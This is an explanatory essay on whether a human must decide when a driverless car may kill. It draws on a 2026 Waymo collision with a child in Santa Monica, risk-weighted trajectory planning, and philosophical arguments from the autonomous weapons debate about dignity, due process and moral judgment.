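# Should a human decide when a driverless car may kill? Human control, accountability and the principle against killing by machine

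## What life-and-death decisions does a driverless car make, and what would a human in the loop be?

A driverless car does all the driving within a permitted area, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Waymo has offered the public rides in such cars since 2020. These cars can kill, and people disagree about whether software should ever choose a manoeuvre that determines who dies. Some hold that no machine may choose to kill a human being. This principle comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, in which Human Rights Watch (2012) objected to giving machines power over who lives and who dies. Others reply that no human could step in fast enough to help. They also argue that automated driving saves lives, and Waymo claims its own record on injury crashes already shows this.

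At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was the last of five queuing at a stop sign. She went round the front of it and hurried into the road from behind a large SUV. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

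Software decided how hard to brake and whether to swerve, using a method that engineers had chosen beforehand. There was nobody in the car to make those decisions. After the collision, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later sent the car directions to the kerb.

The car had also made an earlier decision, about its speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact, and that by the company's own model a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14. That comparison takes the situation as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a wider investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution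 near a school at drop-off time, including in its speed.

A rough calculation shows how much may depend on that. The energy that brakes must remove rises with the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 removes 17² − 6² = 253 units. A car reaching the same spot at 15 mph would have had only 15² = 225 units to lose, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it touched her. The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone, where the limit was 25. The speeds are rounded, and a slower car would have reached the spot at a different moment, so the calculation can't establish fault, but it suggests that the speed selected before any child was in view mattered about as much as the braking.

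### From sensors to steering

Driverless-car software usually works in sequence. It senses its surroundings, predicts how other road users will move, scores possible paths and follows the one with the best score. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published one such planner with its code. It is a research algorithm, not a company's product, but anyone can inspect it.

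A driverless car's cameras and other sensors always give it an uncertain picture of the road. Transport researcher Noah Goodall gives an example in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). The software might be 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, estimate a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and be 98% certain that the car's blind spot is clear. It has to use estimates like these to decide whether to change lanes.

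For the prediction step, Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network, a program that has learned from examples how road users tend to move. It gives each person or vehicle nearby a most likely path, with a bell curve of probability spread around it. The planner then generates many candidate paths for the car itself and works out, for every path and every road user, the probability of a collision. It multiplies that probability by the harm the collision would do:

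risk = probability of collision × harm

Harm runs from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst injury). The formula uses speed, the angle and place of impact, and the masses of both parties, since the lighter one is jolted more. The team fitted it to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people on foot or on bicycles. They deliberately left out age and gender, and declined to rank death against a lifelong disabling injury.

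The planner then scores each possible path. In ordinary driving, the score is the sum of three terms, for risk, discomfort and lost time. The planner follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, then repeats the process. It cannot choose a path whose risk exceeds a ceiling, the "maximum acceptable risk", as long as some path below the ceiling exists, so the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too dangerous. In an emergency, when no acceptable path is left, the planner drops discomfort and time from the sum and minimises risk alone.

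The risk ceiling cannot be zero, because every path on a public road carries some chance of collision. A planner that allowed no risk would never move the car. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Emergency, routine and rule

A life-and-death decision here means any choice between actions that changes who is likely to die. Driverless cars involve three kinds of these decisions, which differ in how much time is available and who or what makes them.

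The decision most people have in mind is the emergency manoeuvre, which means braking, swerving or both in the last moments before a likely collision. Sometimes every available manoeuvre would probably hurt someone. Philosophers study these unavoidable collisions through dilemmas such as the trolley problem. Such cases are rare. Goodall grants that the vast majority of drivers will never be in a fatal collision, let alone one that leaves time to reflect. In Santa Monica only one person was at risk, so there was no choice between victims.

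*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) argues that a driverless car makes ethical decisions throughout a journey, because it has to accept some risk and divide it among people. At 100 km/h, a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop, and a loaded articulated lorry about eight. Perfectly safe travel would require an accurate forecast of what everybody nearby will do in that time, which nobody can make. Some risk therefore remains even if the sensors and software are flawless, and the way the car drives affects who bears it. For example, a car that moves over to give a cyclist room takes on a little more risk from oncoming traffic.

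Goodall argues that human drivers also transfer risk, whether or not they notice any ethics in it, for instance when they speed or cross the centre line to pass a cyclist. Software changes the scale. Goodall points out in the later paper that once code fixes the position in the lane, the gap to a pedestrian and the following distance, any imbalance in crash risk turns into a corresponding number of actual crashes.

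His best illustration is a patent from Google's self-driving car project. A self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. It moves away from the truck and towards the small car to keep the total danger down. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though none of them agreed to this.

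A second Google patent scores very different harms on the same scale. It concerns a car stuck behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it lists penalties for edging into the next lane. Each penalty is a magnitude multiplied by a probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing the view from one camera has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so both have a penalty of 1. The figures are only examples, and Goodall warns that no working system need use them. Still, any planner that adds risk and convenience into one total has an implicit exchange rate between them.

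Goodall's argument seems sound as far as it goes. It rests on only two premises, that some risk always remains and that different paths give it to different people, and both are hard to deny. But it doesn't show that leaving a cyclist ten centimetres less room is the same sort of act as selecting a victim. The change in anyone's chance of dying is minute, and no one is singled out. Someone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill may accept the whole argument and still say that they object to a different kind of act.

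The third kind of decision is the rule that engineers fix at design time. Goodall (2014) notes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a human driver can decide how to crash in the moment, whereas a programmer defined the automated car's response months or years before. The simplest form of this rule multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability, then adds up the results for each path. Goodall regards the probabilities as the hard part technically and the severities as the hard part morally, because somebody has to put death, injury and damaged property on one scale.

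People make this decision with time to think, but without knowing whom it will affect. The decision is easiest to find when the planner uses an explicit sum. Goodall favours such sums partly because investigators can trace the calculation after a crash and adjust it. A system that learned to drive from examples may contain no single identifiable number for the weight given to a cyclist's safety.

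### A lorry, a cyclist and two positions in the lane

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a rule set at design time governs routine risk. A driverless car with one passenger is travelling between a lorry in the lane to its left and a cyclist on its right. It can keep left, closer to the lorry, or keep right, closer to the cyclist. Suppose a collision with the lorry would harm the passenger by 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a collision with the car would harm the cyclist by 0.8. The example leaves out the lorry driver, whom a car can hardly hurt.

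| Invented figures, per million passes | Keep left, near the lorry | Keep right, near the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 1 | 3 |
| Cyclist's risk (collisions × 0.8) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Collisions with the lorry | 6 | 2 |
| Passenger's risk (collisions × 0.3) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total, both people weighted equally | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Total, passenger's risk counted twice | 4.4 | 3.6 |

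With equal weights, the left-hand position has the lower weighted risk, so the car leaves the cyclist more room. If the engineers count the passenger's risk twice, the right-hand position has the lower weighted risk and the car moves towards the cyclist, even though nothing on the road has changed. The switch happens as soon as the passenger's weight passes one and a third.

The effect adds up across a fleet. In ten million such passes, weighting the passenger more heavily would raise the number of cyclists hit from 10 to 30 and cut collisions with lorries from 60 to 20. Total collisions would fall from 70 to 50, so a company that counted only crashes would report an improvement even though total harm had risen. Goodall cites a related worry from the philosopher Patrick Lin that a fall in overall deaths may be unacceptable if one group, such as cyclists, is worse off as a result.

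Manufacturers have a commercial reason to give passengers' safety more weight because, as Geisslinger and colleagues observe, passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs. In planning research, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) uses the term "egoistic risk cost" and also considers risk from the perspective of other road users, such as a cyclist, for whom a collision is far worse than for the people in the car.

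Geisslinger and colleagues' remedy is to combine several weighted principles. One term minimises average risk. Another penalises inequality, and in the example it would also favour keeping left, because the gap between the two people's risks is 1.0 there and 1.8 on the right. A third is based on the worst possible harm, largely regardless of how likely it is. It doesn't help choose between the two positions here, because the worst harm in both is the cyclist's 0.8.

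Their last term discounts the risk to a road user who is responsible for the danger, say by breaking a traffic rule. In the example, discounting the cyclist's risk by just over a quarter would be enough to send the car to the right. The team leave the size of the discount, and so how much less room a cyclist without lights might get, to future research and public deliberation.

### In, on and out of the loop

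The standard terms for a human's role in these decisions come from discussions of weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how involved a person is in each use of force, and the terms apply to cars with little change.

With a human in the loop, the car cannot carry out a manoeuvre until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the car acts by itself while a person watches and can overrule it. With the human out of the loop, the car acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

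Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to count. It quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and proponent of such weapons, who wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. By the same test, a person watching a driverless car on a screen is on the loop for a given manoeuvre only if they have the time and information to change it.

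The terms describe a person's relation to one decision, so the term that applies can change within a single journey. In Santa Monica the human was out of the loop when the car braked. Minutes or seconds later a person was involved through remote assistance, in which distant staff send advice to a car that continues to drive itself. The engineers who set the weights made arguably the most important decision affecting who gets hurt, but they were not in the loop as defined here, because no particular manoeuvre waited for their approval.

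Engineers use another scale, from the standards body SAE International, to describe how a human and a car divide the work of driving. It runs from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive anywhere. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) groups Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support systems". At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, so a human is nominally on the loop. Levels 3 to 5 are "automated driving systems". At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them. At Level 4 the system doesn't need a driver to take over, and it brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, but it works only in certain places or conditions.

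Responsibility for avoiding a crash also moves from the driver to the system at Level 3. From that level upwards the system performs the complete driving task, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) counts crash avoidance as part of that task. The levels don't measure how well the system avoids crashes. Waymo describes the system that hit the girl in Santa Monica as Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 car, so the driverless cars now on the road are Level 4. They are designed to work without a driver who takes over in an emergency, so any human in or on the loop would have to be somewhere else.

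## Why hold that no machine may ever choose to kill?

Campaigners first wrote the principle against killing by machine for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. In September 2009 four academics, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). In its mission statement, which Asaro quotes in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the group called for an international discussion of a ban on such weapons and proposed that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

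In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Mark Gubrud (2012) recalls presenting the first version of ICRAC's Berlin Statement, drafted in 2010. He notes that ICRAC's mission statement only proposed a topic for discussion, whereas the Berlin Statement declared it "unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon the application of force". The Berlin Statement covered all violence in war, whether or not anyone died, and required at least one human to be personally responsible for each decision. Gubrud says the group declared this principle because the threat was new, and did not claim to have proved it from law or philosophy.

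Asaro tried to give the principle the justification it lacked. In his version, nobody can legitimately give an automated process the authority to start using lethal force, and a human must make an informed decision in every case. He applies this to police, border guards, prison staff and private security as well as armies, and to any automated process "however good it might be".

The best-known wording of this principle comes from Pope Francis, who addressed the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, at their summit in Italy in June 2024. In his prepared text, Francis (2024) called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and added, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He also said that human dignity depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make, according to the US bishops' conference report *World needs urgent political action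 to guide AI, pope tells G7* (USCCB, 2024).

His successor, Leo XIV, returned to the subject in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the encyclical's demand that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* quotes a broader sentence, which rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. An encyclical is among the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, so *Magnifica Humanitas* carries more weight than *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier note from Vatican departments that also warned against these weapons. Governments have not yet put such a rule into a treaty, but they discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention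 on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose next review conference is due in November 2026.

These wordings do not all forbid the same thing. Francis says that no machine should choose to kill a person, while Asaro says that a human must make that decision. A landmine seems to pass Francis's test, because it chooses nothing and explodes under whoever steps on it. It fails Asaro's test because nobody considered the person it killed, and he accepts that mines are forerunners of the weapons he wants to ban. The difference also matters for weapons that can call off their own attacks, which are discussed below.

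### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report on lethal robots that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have life-and-death powers over humans. A machine cannot die, and it does not understand what its victim is losing. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) quotes this argument and criticises it. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer urged campaigners to argue first from dignity rather than from the danger to civilians, because better technology might one day reduce that danger.

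The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Killing a person is compatible with their dignity only if the killer recognises them as a person and decides, in that light, that the killing is justified.
2. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person. It matches sensor readings to a description of a target.
3. So a machine that selects and kills someone violates that person's dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot them.
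4. Nothing can justify violating someone's dignity.

Dieter Birnbacher disputes the first step in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016). He doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in any way that conventional weapons do not. An artillery crew may never see the people they kill, and a bomber crew may know only their targets' coordinates. If such killings are compatible with dignity, dignity doesn't require the killer to recognise the victim. If they are not, the argument is also an objection to much ordinary warfare and gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons.

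A defender can reply that the gunner is still a person who decided to fire and could have refused, but the commander who releases an autonomous weapon could also have refused. The reply works only if the robot, not the commander, is the killer. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a co-founder of ICRAC, thinks these weapons do fail to respect an enemy's humanity, but he concedes that the strongest form of the argument depends on treating the robot as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the disrespect rests on convention.

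Conventions about respect can matter a great deal. Spitting on a grave, for example, insults the dead even though it hurts nobody. But conventions can change, so they are a poor basis for holding that no machine may ever choose to kill.

The stronger form of the dignity argument works only if a machine is enough of an agent to kill on its own account but not enough of one to understand what it is doing. A simpler machine looks more like a tool, which would make the commander the killer, but the more a machine resembles an agent, the less obvious it is that it could never recognise a person. Machines that fall between the two may well exist, but that needs an argument, which the slogan about morality and mortality doesn't provide.

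### Due process

Asaro's own argument comes from law. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He addresses the moral question so that later improvements in the technology cannot refute him.

Asaro begins from the right to life, which others may override only under limited conditions. Somebody has to determine whether those conditions hold in each case. In his account, due process is essentially the right to question the rules and how they apply to one's own case, and to appeal to human understanding. Fixed rules can't answer such an appeal, because the person may be arguing that the rules themselves don't fit. He concludes that no automated process can legitimately determine that killing someone is justified.

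He illustrates the need for interpretation with Red Cross guidance on when civilians who join in a war lose their protection from attack. Their act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. If a villager points soldiers down a road and they ambush a patrol there, whether the villager meets all three conditions depends on what he knew, what he meant to do and how closely his gesture was tied to the ambush.

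Asaro argues that if a machine turned out to be better than soldiers at such distinctions, it should advise them. The soldiers would benefit from its accuracy, and a human would still decide. That person would need training, information and enough time to think, or the approval would be a formality.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh draws the opposite lesson from law. He argues that we should automate its administration and enforcement as far as possible, because law and automata have a similar structure and designers can build automata without human biases and failings. A defendant facing a prejudiced judge, for example, might well prefer an impartial program.

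Asaro would reply that human judgment is part of justice, so even a perfectly accurate automated court would not be doing justice. That is plausible for a trial, where the accused can speak and a judge has to listen, but much less plausible for a battle. A soldier holds no hearing before shooting an enemy, and the enemy can't question the decision. At most, he gets a moment of silent deliberation by a stranger and perhaps an inquiry afterwards. Gubrud notes that in practice the main external check on a commander's judgment of excessive harm is possible later review, and he asks why review couldn't regulate a machine's decisions in the same way.

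Asaro also replies to the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who complained that the objection to killer robots stops at a moral principle that people either accept or reject. He answers that the law of war already contains the principle, because its rules assume that a human will interpret them. The rules do assume this, but their drafters had only human soldiers to write for, so the assumption doesn't show whether they would have excluded machines.

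### Judgment that no rulebook contains

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought that most objections to autonomous weapons depended on faults that engineers might fix. Their *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) offers two that do not. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), by John Danaher, reconstructs the first of them roughly like this:

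1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can write moral judgment down as a complete set of principles.
2. Nobody can write it down in that way, even in principle.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

A ban needs one more premise, that nothing without moral judgment may decide to kill.

For the second premise, the three philosophers rely on John McDowell, among others. He held that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For example, a rule might forbid a soldier to shoot an enemy who has put down his rifle. If one enemy puts his down to reach for a detonator, the rule needs an exception for reaching, but that exception would be wrong for an enemy reaching for a bandage. Someone with good judgment handles both cases without consulting a list of exceptions, and any such list will eventually fail to cover some case. Leo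 makes a similar claim in the encyclical, which USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* quotes as saying that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation".

The first premise is the weak one. Danaher pointed out in 2015 that machine learning might get round it, because a system that learns from many sample cases doesn't need anyone to write the principles down. Developers now build most advanced AI by training it on examples, so the picture of a machine following a moral rulebook is less accurate than it was then. The lack of a complete rulebook therefore can't show that trained systems lack moral judgment, though this doesn't prove that they have it.

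In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Ross Bellaby (2021) argues that a weapon that has learned its behaviour still works within limits its makers set, so it is not a full ethical agent. An AI that could reflect on its instructions and reject them might count as one, but he thinks it would be too unpredictable to arm. He adds that anyone writing moral rules for a weapon must first choose between ethical theories. A list of absolute prohibitions, for instance, will sometimes forbid what a weighing of harms and benefits would require. His case against arming machines therefore depends on how independent the machine is, and partly on who answers for what it does, rather than on whether morality fits into rules.

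The added premise can also be challenged. Danaher gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and misreads the battlefield, and so selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. An autonomous weapon without moral judgment does so 5% of the time. In a hundred attacks, insisting on the soldier means accepting 15 more wrongful ones because of how the decisions were reached. Purves and his co-authors distinguish mistakes about the facts, mistakes in moral judgment, and mistakes in carrying out a sound decision. They concede that machines might make fewer mistakes about facts and execution, and that the comparison has some force. Their main reply to it is their second argument.

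### The sociopathic soldier

This argument would apply even to a weapon that never attacked the wrong person. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser ask us to imagine a sociopathic soldier fighting on the just side of a war. He cannot see the harm he does to someone as a reason against doing it, though he isn't cruel and gets no pleasure from killing. He obeys his orders and the laws of war, and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also describe a racist soldier, who keeps to the same rules but kills out of hatred.

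They argue that the wrong in both cases lies in the soldier's reasons, since his conduct is faultless. Just war theory has long required right intention as well as right conduct, and they hold that this applies to individual combatants. An autonomous weapon is much like the sociopath, because it either has no beliefs or desires and so doesn't act for reasons at all, or at least cannot act for moral reasons. So if it is wrong to send the sociopath to war, it is also wrong to send the weapon.

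Real armies pose a difficulty for this view. Garry Young argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) that regular troops are likely to act for the right reason, but nobody can guarantee it, whereas an autonomous weapon cannot act for the wrong one. He thinks this makes the weapon preferable to real troops as far as reasons for acting go, though an idealised army would be better still.

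Purves and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They accept that some sociopaths will get into any army, because screening is imperfect. But they say that foreseeing this is very different from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight, and that deploying autonomous weapons would be more like the policy. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer Young's comparison. Knowing that deploying the weapon is a policy doesn't help a commander who must choose between a platoon in which a few soldiers hate the enemy and a weapon that cannot hate.

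The analogy may also not transfer well to machines. The sociopath disturbs us partly because he is a human being and ought to care, and perhaps partly because we worry about what he would do when nobody was watching, even though the example stipulates that he behaves. Neither reason clearly applies to a machine, just as we don't think worse of a bullet because it is indifferent to the person it hits.

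The authors answer that a bullet doesn't choose whom to kill, and neither does an ordinary landmine. They accept that an improved landmine, one that could tell soldiers from civilians, would be open to a serious moral objection that the ordinary one escapes, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons. They add that it would also be a moral improvement, since it would spare civilians, and that one has to weigh the two. Many people will find it odd that a mine becomes open to a new moral objection when it is made to spare civilians. But because the authors weigh the objection against the benefit, they don't have to say that the ordinary mine is better.

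### Absolute or outweighable

Philosophers call a reason of this kind *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts but other reasons can outweigh it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim a strong pro tanto reason against letting autonomous weapons make life-or-death decisions, and say expressly that they are not arguing for an absolute prohibition. They accept that other reasons could outweigh theirs, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers.

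The argument from rules cannot support an absolute ban. It rests on what machines lack, and Danaher's figures show why that lack might not be decisive. An absolute ban has to rest on dignity or due process. Many people think that no benefit can justify violating someone's dignity, and Asaro says that no measure of performance would make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a human in matters of justice. Either argument would support an absolute ban if its premises held. The weak premises are that the machine is really the killer and that a battlefield has any process to protect.

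Someone can reject the absolute principle without counting how many lives machines would save. Most philosophers who had defended killer robots appealed to better consequences, but Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend them within just war theory, without assuming that saving more lives can simply override the rights of a few.

Supporters of the principle have found it hard to apply without exceptions. Gubrud, who wanted a treaty based on the rule that machines shall not decide to kill, thought any credible treaty would have to exempt point defences. These are guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles and shells in seconds, too fast for a human to decide. An absolutist might say that no exemption is needed, since a gun that fires at a missile does not choose to kill anyone. That argument would not cover a system that shot down a piloted aircraft.

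He also imagines a missile that analyses its target in the last split second, too late for a human to intervene, and aborts if it detects people nearby. It would be clearly better than a missile that always explodes but, as Gubrud observes, it would in effect be deciding whether to kill. A rule against machines choosing to kill, read strictly, seems to forbid this missile and allow the more dangerous one.

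Asaro's wording works better. If a human must approve every killing, a machine may still be free to cancel one, because cancelling kills no one whom a human has not already decided to kill. The rule is coherent and can remain absolute. But it gives up the idea that machines must have no part in deciding who lives, because the missile may spare people and its software therefore affects who dies. The missile may never attack someone whom no human has considered.

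### What people's aversion is worth as evidence

In a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Purves and Jenkins observe that many people find the idea of machines killing humans grotesque, yet critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. One response is to treat the reaction as evidence for the principle. Gubrud instead saw it as a way to drive a campaign, because he thought almost everyone who considered the idea abhorred it, but repugnance could serve that purpose whether or not the principle is true.

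Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). In the first six, people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Statistically, the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel accounted for at least part of this aversion. In the fifth and sixth studies, people were averse even when the decisions had good outcomes. The last three studies each tested one way to make machines more acceptable: limiting the machine to advice, making it seem more able to feel, and making it seem more expert. Some of these showed promise, but the aversion was hard to remove.

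Of these results, the most useful for the principle is that people still objected when the outcome was good. If they objected only because they expected machines to make mistakes, a good outcome should have reassured them. Moral philosophers regularly treat stable reactions to cases as evidence, and the case of the sociopathic soldier depends on one such reaction. The link between people's objections and their beliefs about minds also fits the arguments from dignity and right reasons, in both of which a machine lacks some understanding a killer ought to have.

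But the studies cannot show that this lack matters morally, because the participants may have just assumed that it does. The studies also found the aversion in medicine, where hardly anyone proposes an absolute ban on machines making moral decisions, so it can't be a response to killing alone. And people can prefer a human to decide but still accept a machine if enough depends on it. To test whether people hold the absolute principle, researchers would have to raise the benefits of letting the machine decide and see whether people ever gave way. If people still refused however great the benefits, that would be some evidence that they believe the principle, though they could all be wrong. If they gave way, that would suggest that they treat the machine's lack of understanding as a pro tanto reason against letting it decide, as Purves and his co-authors do.

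## Does a principle made for weapons apply to cars?

Philosophers have mostly treated killer robots and driverless cars as separate subjects. *Autonomy Is the New Black*, a paper from the Canadian Forces College, observes that people ask how to program cars to act ethically, but ask whether it is ethical to make weapons autonomous at all. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls this a double standard. He argues that almost every argument against autonomous weapons also counts against driverless cars, so we should accept both or reject both. He says he is pointing out a bias in the debate, not defending the weapons.

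His conclusion doesn't follow from the parallels alone. The risk of infection counts against both a heart operation and a tattoo, but we can accept one and reject the other because their benefits differ. In the same way, a pro tanto reason against letting machines choose who dies could be outweighed for cars and still be decisive for weapons. Someone who holds the principle as absolute can't give this answer, because if the principle covers cars, no number of lives saved would justify them.

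### The double standard

Dombrovszki examines five objections to autonomous weapons. One is that an army with such weapons would risk fewer of its own soldiers and so go to war more readily, often unjustly. He replies, borrowing Strawser's defence of drones, that gunpowder, steam and nuclear weapons also gave one side a temporary advantage, so the objection would condemn nearly all new military technology. That may be a good reply, but it compares autonomous weapons with other weapons, not with cars. The closest parallel is that cheap driverless rides might lead people to travel more, but extra journeys are not unjust in the way that extra wars often are. Someone can therefore apply this objection to autonomous weapons and not to driverless cars without a double standard.

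Dombrovszki next considers malfunction, hacking and theft. A faulty or hijacked weapon could kill people, but so could a car, and few people conclude that engineers should stop developing cars. He even suggests that the weapons pose less risk, because they would operate only in militarised zones, where a failure would hurt only combatants. That suggestion is weak, because armies also fight in cities and a thief is unlikely to leave a stolen weapon on the battlefield. Still, both technologies carry these risks, and the difference is one of degree. The risks also have little to do with the principle, which concerns what a machine may decide when it is working properly.

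Human Rights Watch had also argued that autonomous weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians or judge how much force was proportionate. Dombrovszki replies that city driving requires equally hard judgments. A car has to follow a police officer's hand signals, cope with drivers who break the rules, and perhaps decide whether exceeding the speed limit by 10% is appropriate. He admits that only experience can show how well either machine would perform. Driverless cars have now carried the public for years, but their record is not evidence about weapons.

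Cars and weapons also have to recognise different things. A car should avoid hitting anyone, so it can brake without knowing whether the figure ahead is a police officer or a schoolgirl. A weapon has to work out which people it may attack, and some of them try to look like civilians. Dombrovszki thinks this doesn't matter, because everyone has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians. But his hard cases include guerrillas who wear no uniform, who have an obvious interest in blurring that distinction.

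He makes a similar complaint about the responsibility gap, which ethicists of war treat as grounds for a ban and ethicists of driving treat as a problem to solve. The two groups could remove this inconsistency by becoming stricter about cars as easily as by becoming more lenient about weapons.

### Peaceful purposes and rare choices

The last of the five objections, the argument from the sociopathic soldier, is that a weapon cannot act for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) hoped that this argument would not also count against technology that most people welcome. It seems at first to count against driverless cars, because a car that must hit one person or another cannot act for moral reasons either. Purves and his colleagues reply that cars exist for a peaceful purpose and that lethal choices are no part of their everyday operation. They add that cars will face such choices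 only rarely, while an autonomous weapon would make them continually.

Dombrovszki thinks the reply about frequency misses the point. Combatants are legitimate targets in war, so he would count only the non-combatants a weapon kills by accident, and on that count he finds little difference between weapons and cars. He also asks how many lethal decisions by a machine would be too many.

His way of counting doesn't work against this argument. The sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate targets, and Purves and his co-authors still think something is wrong with sending him. If they are right, every killing by an autonomous weapon counts, including the lawful ones.

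The question about numbers is harder to dismiss, because rarity depends on what one counts. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a driverless car has to choose between victims once every billion miles. A single car would probably never do so, but a fleet that covered ten billion miles a year would do so about ten times a year, perhaps more often than a weapon that an army kept for emergencies. Rarity can reduce the weight of a pro tanto objection to cars, but if it is always wrong for a machine to choose who dies, the principle applies to cars however rarely they make that choice.

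Dombrovszki takes the reply about purpose more seriously, and suspects that it explains why people are so hostile to these weapons. He answers that a state defending itself may use weapons whatever their technology, and that a state fighting an unjust war acts wrongly whether it uses guns or robots. He adds that in a just war, armies would deploy autonomous weapons to protect innocent civilians and reach peace sooner.

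The claim that technology makes no difference is too strong, and he himself makes exceptions in a footnote for landmines, blinding lasers and expanding bullets, among others. His point about peace confuses an aim with the means to it. An army may sincerely want peace, but its weapons contribute to peace by killing people, whereas nobody's death helps a car get its passenger across town. If it matters morally whether someone means to kill, his answer does not refute the reply about purpose.

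He also argues that perhaps only commanders need the right intentions, because they bear the responsibility for what their soldiers do. But soldiers bear some responsibility too. Courts can punish them for obeying plainly criminal orders, and Purves and colleagues observe that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she is on official duty. He adds that armies want machines without moral sense because such machines follow directions precisely, so the likeness to a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". This doesn't answer the objection. A general who set out to recruit sociopaths would also be getting what he wanted, and people would object all the more.

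Purves and his co-authors say they would not ultimately be concerned if their argument ruled out driverless cars too, because any machine that makes morally serious decisions should first have to meet a high bar. In a passage that Dombrovszki quotes, they add, "It is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar."

Their objection to both is only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it, and they expected driverless cars to make fewer mistakes about facts and execution than human drivers do. They can therefore hold that there is always something wrong with letting a car choose who dies, and that such cars may still be worth having. To accept these cars, someone who holds the absolute principle needs to find a difference between cars and weapons that puts cars outside the principle.

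### Meaning to kill

The most promising difference is between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. Under the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, people pursuing an important enough good may sometimes cause harm as a side effect, even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill people next door, foresees their deaths, while a pilot who bombs their homes to frighten a country into surrender intends them. One test is whether the plan would fail if the victims survived. The first pilot's plan would still succeed, but the second's might not.

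By this test, cars and weapons look very different. An anti-personnel weapon has failed if it attacks a soldier and leaves him unharmed, but if a car swerves away from five people towards one and she jumps clear, the manoeuvre has worked perfectly.

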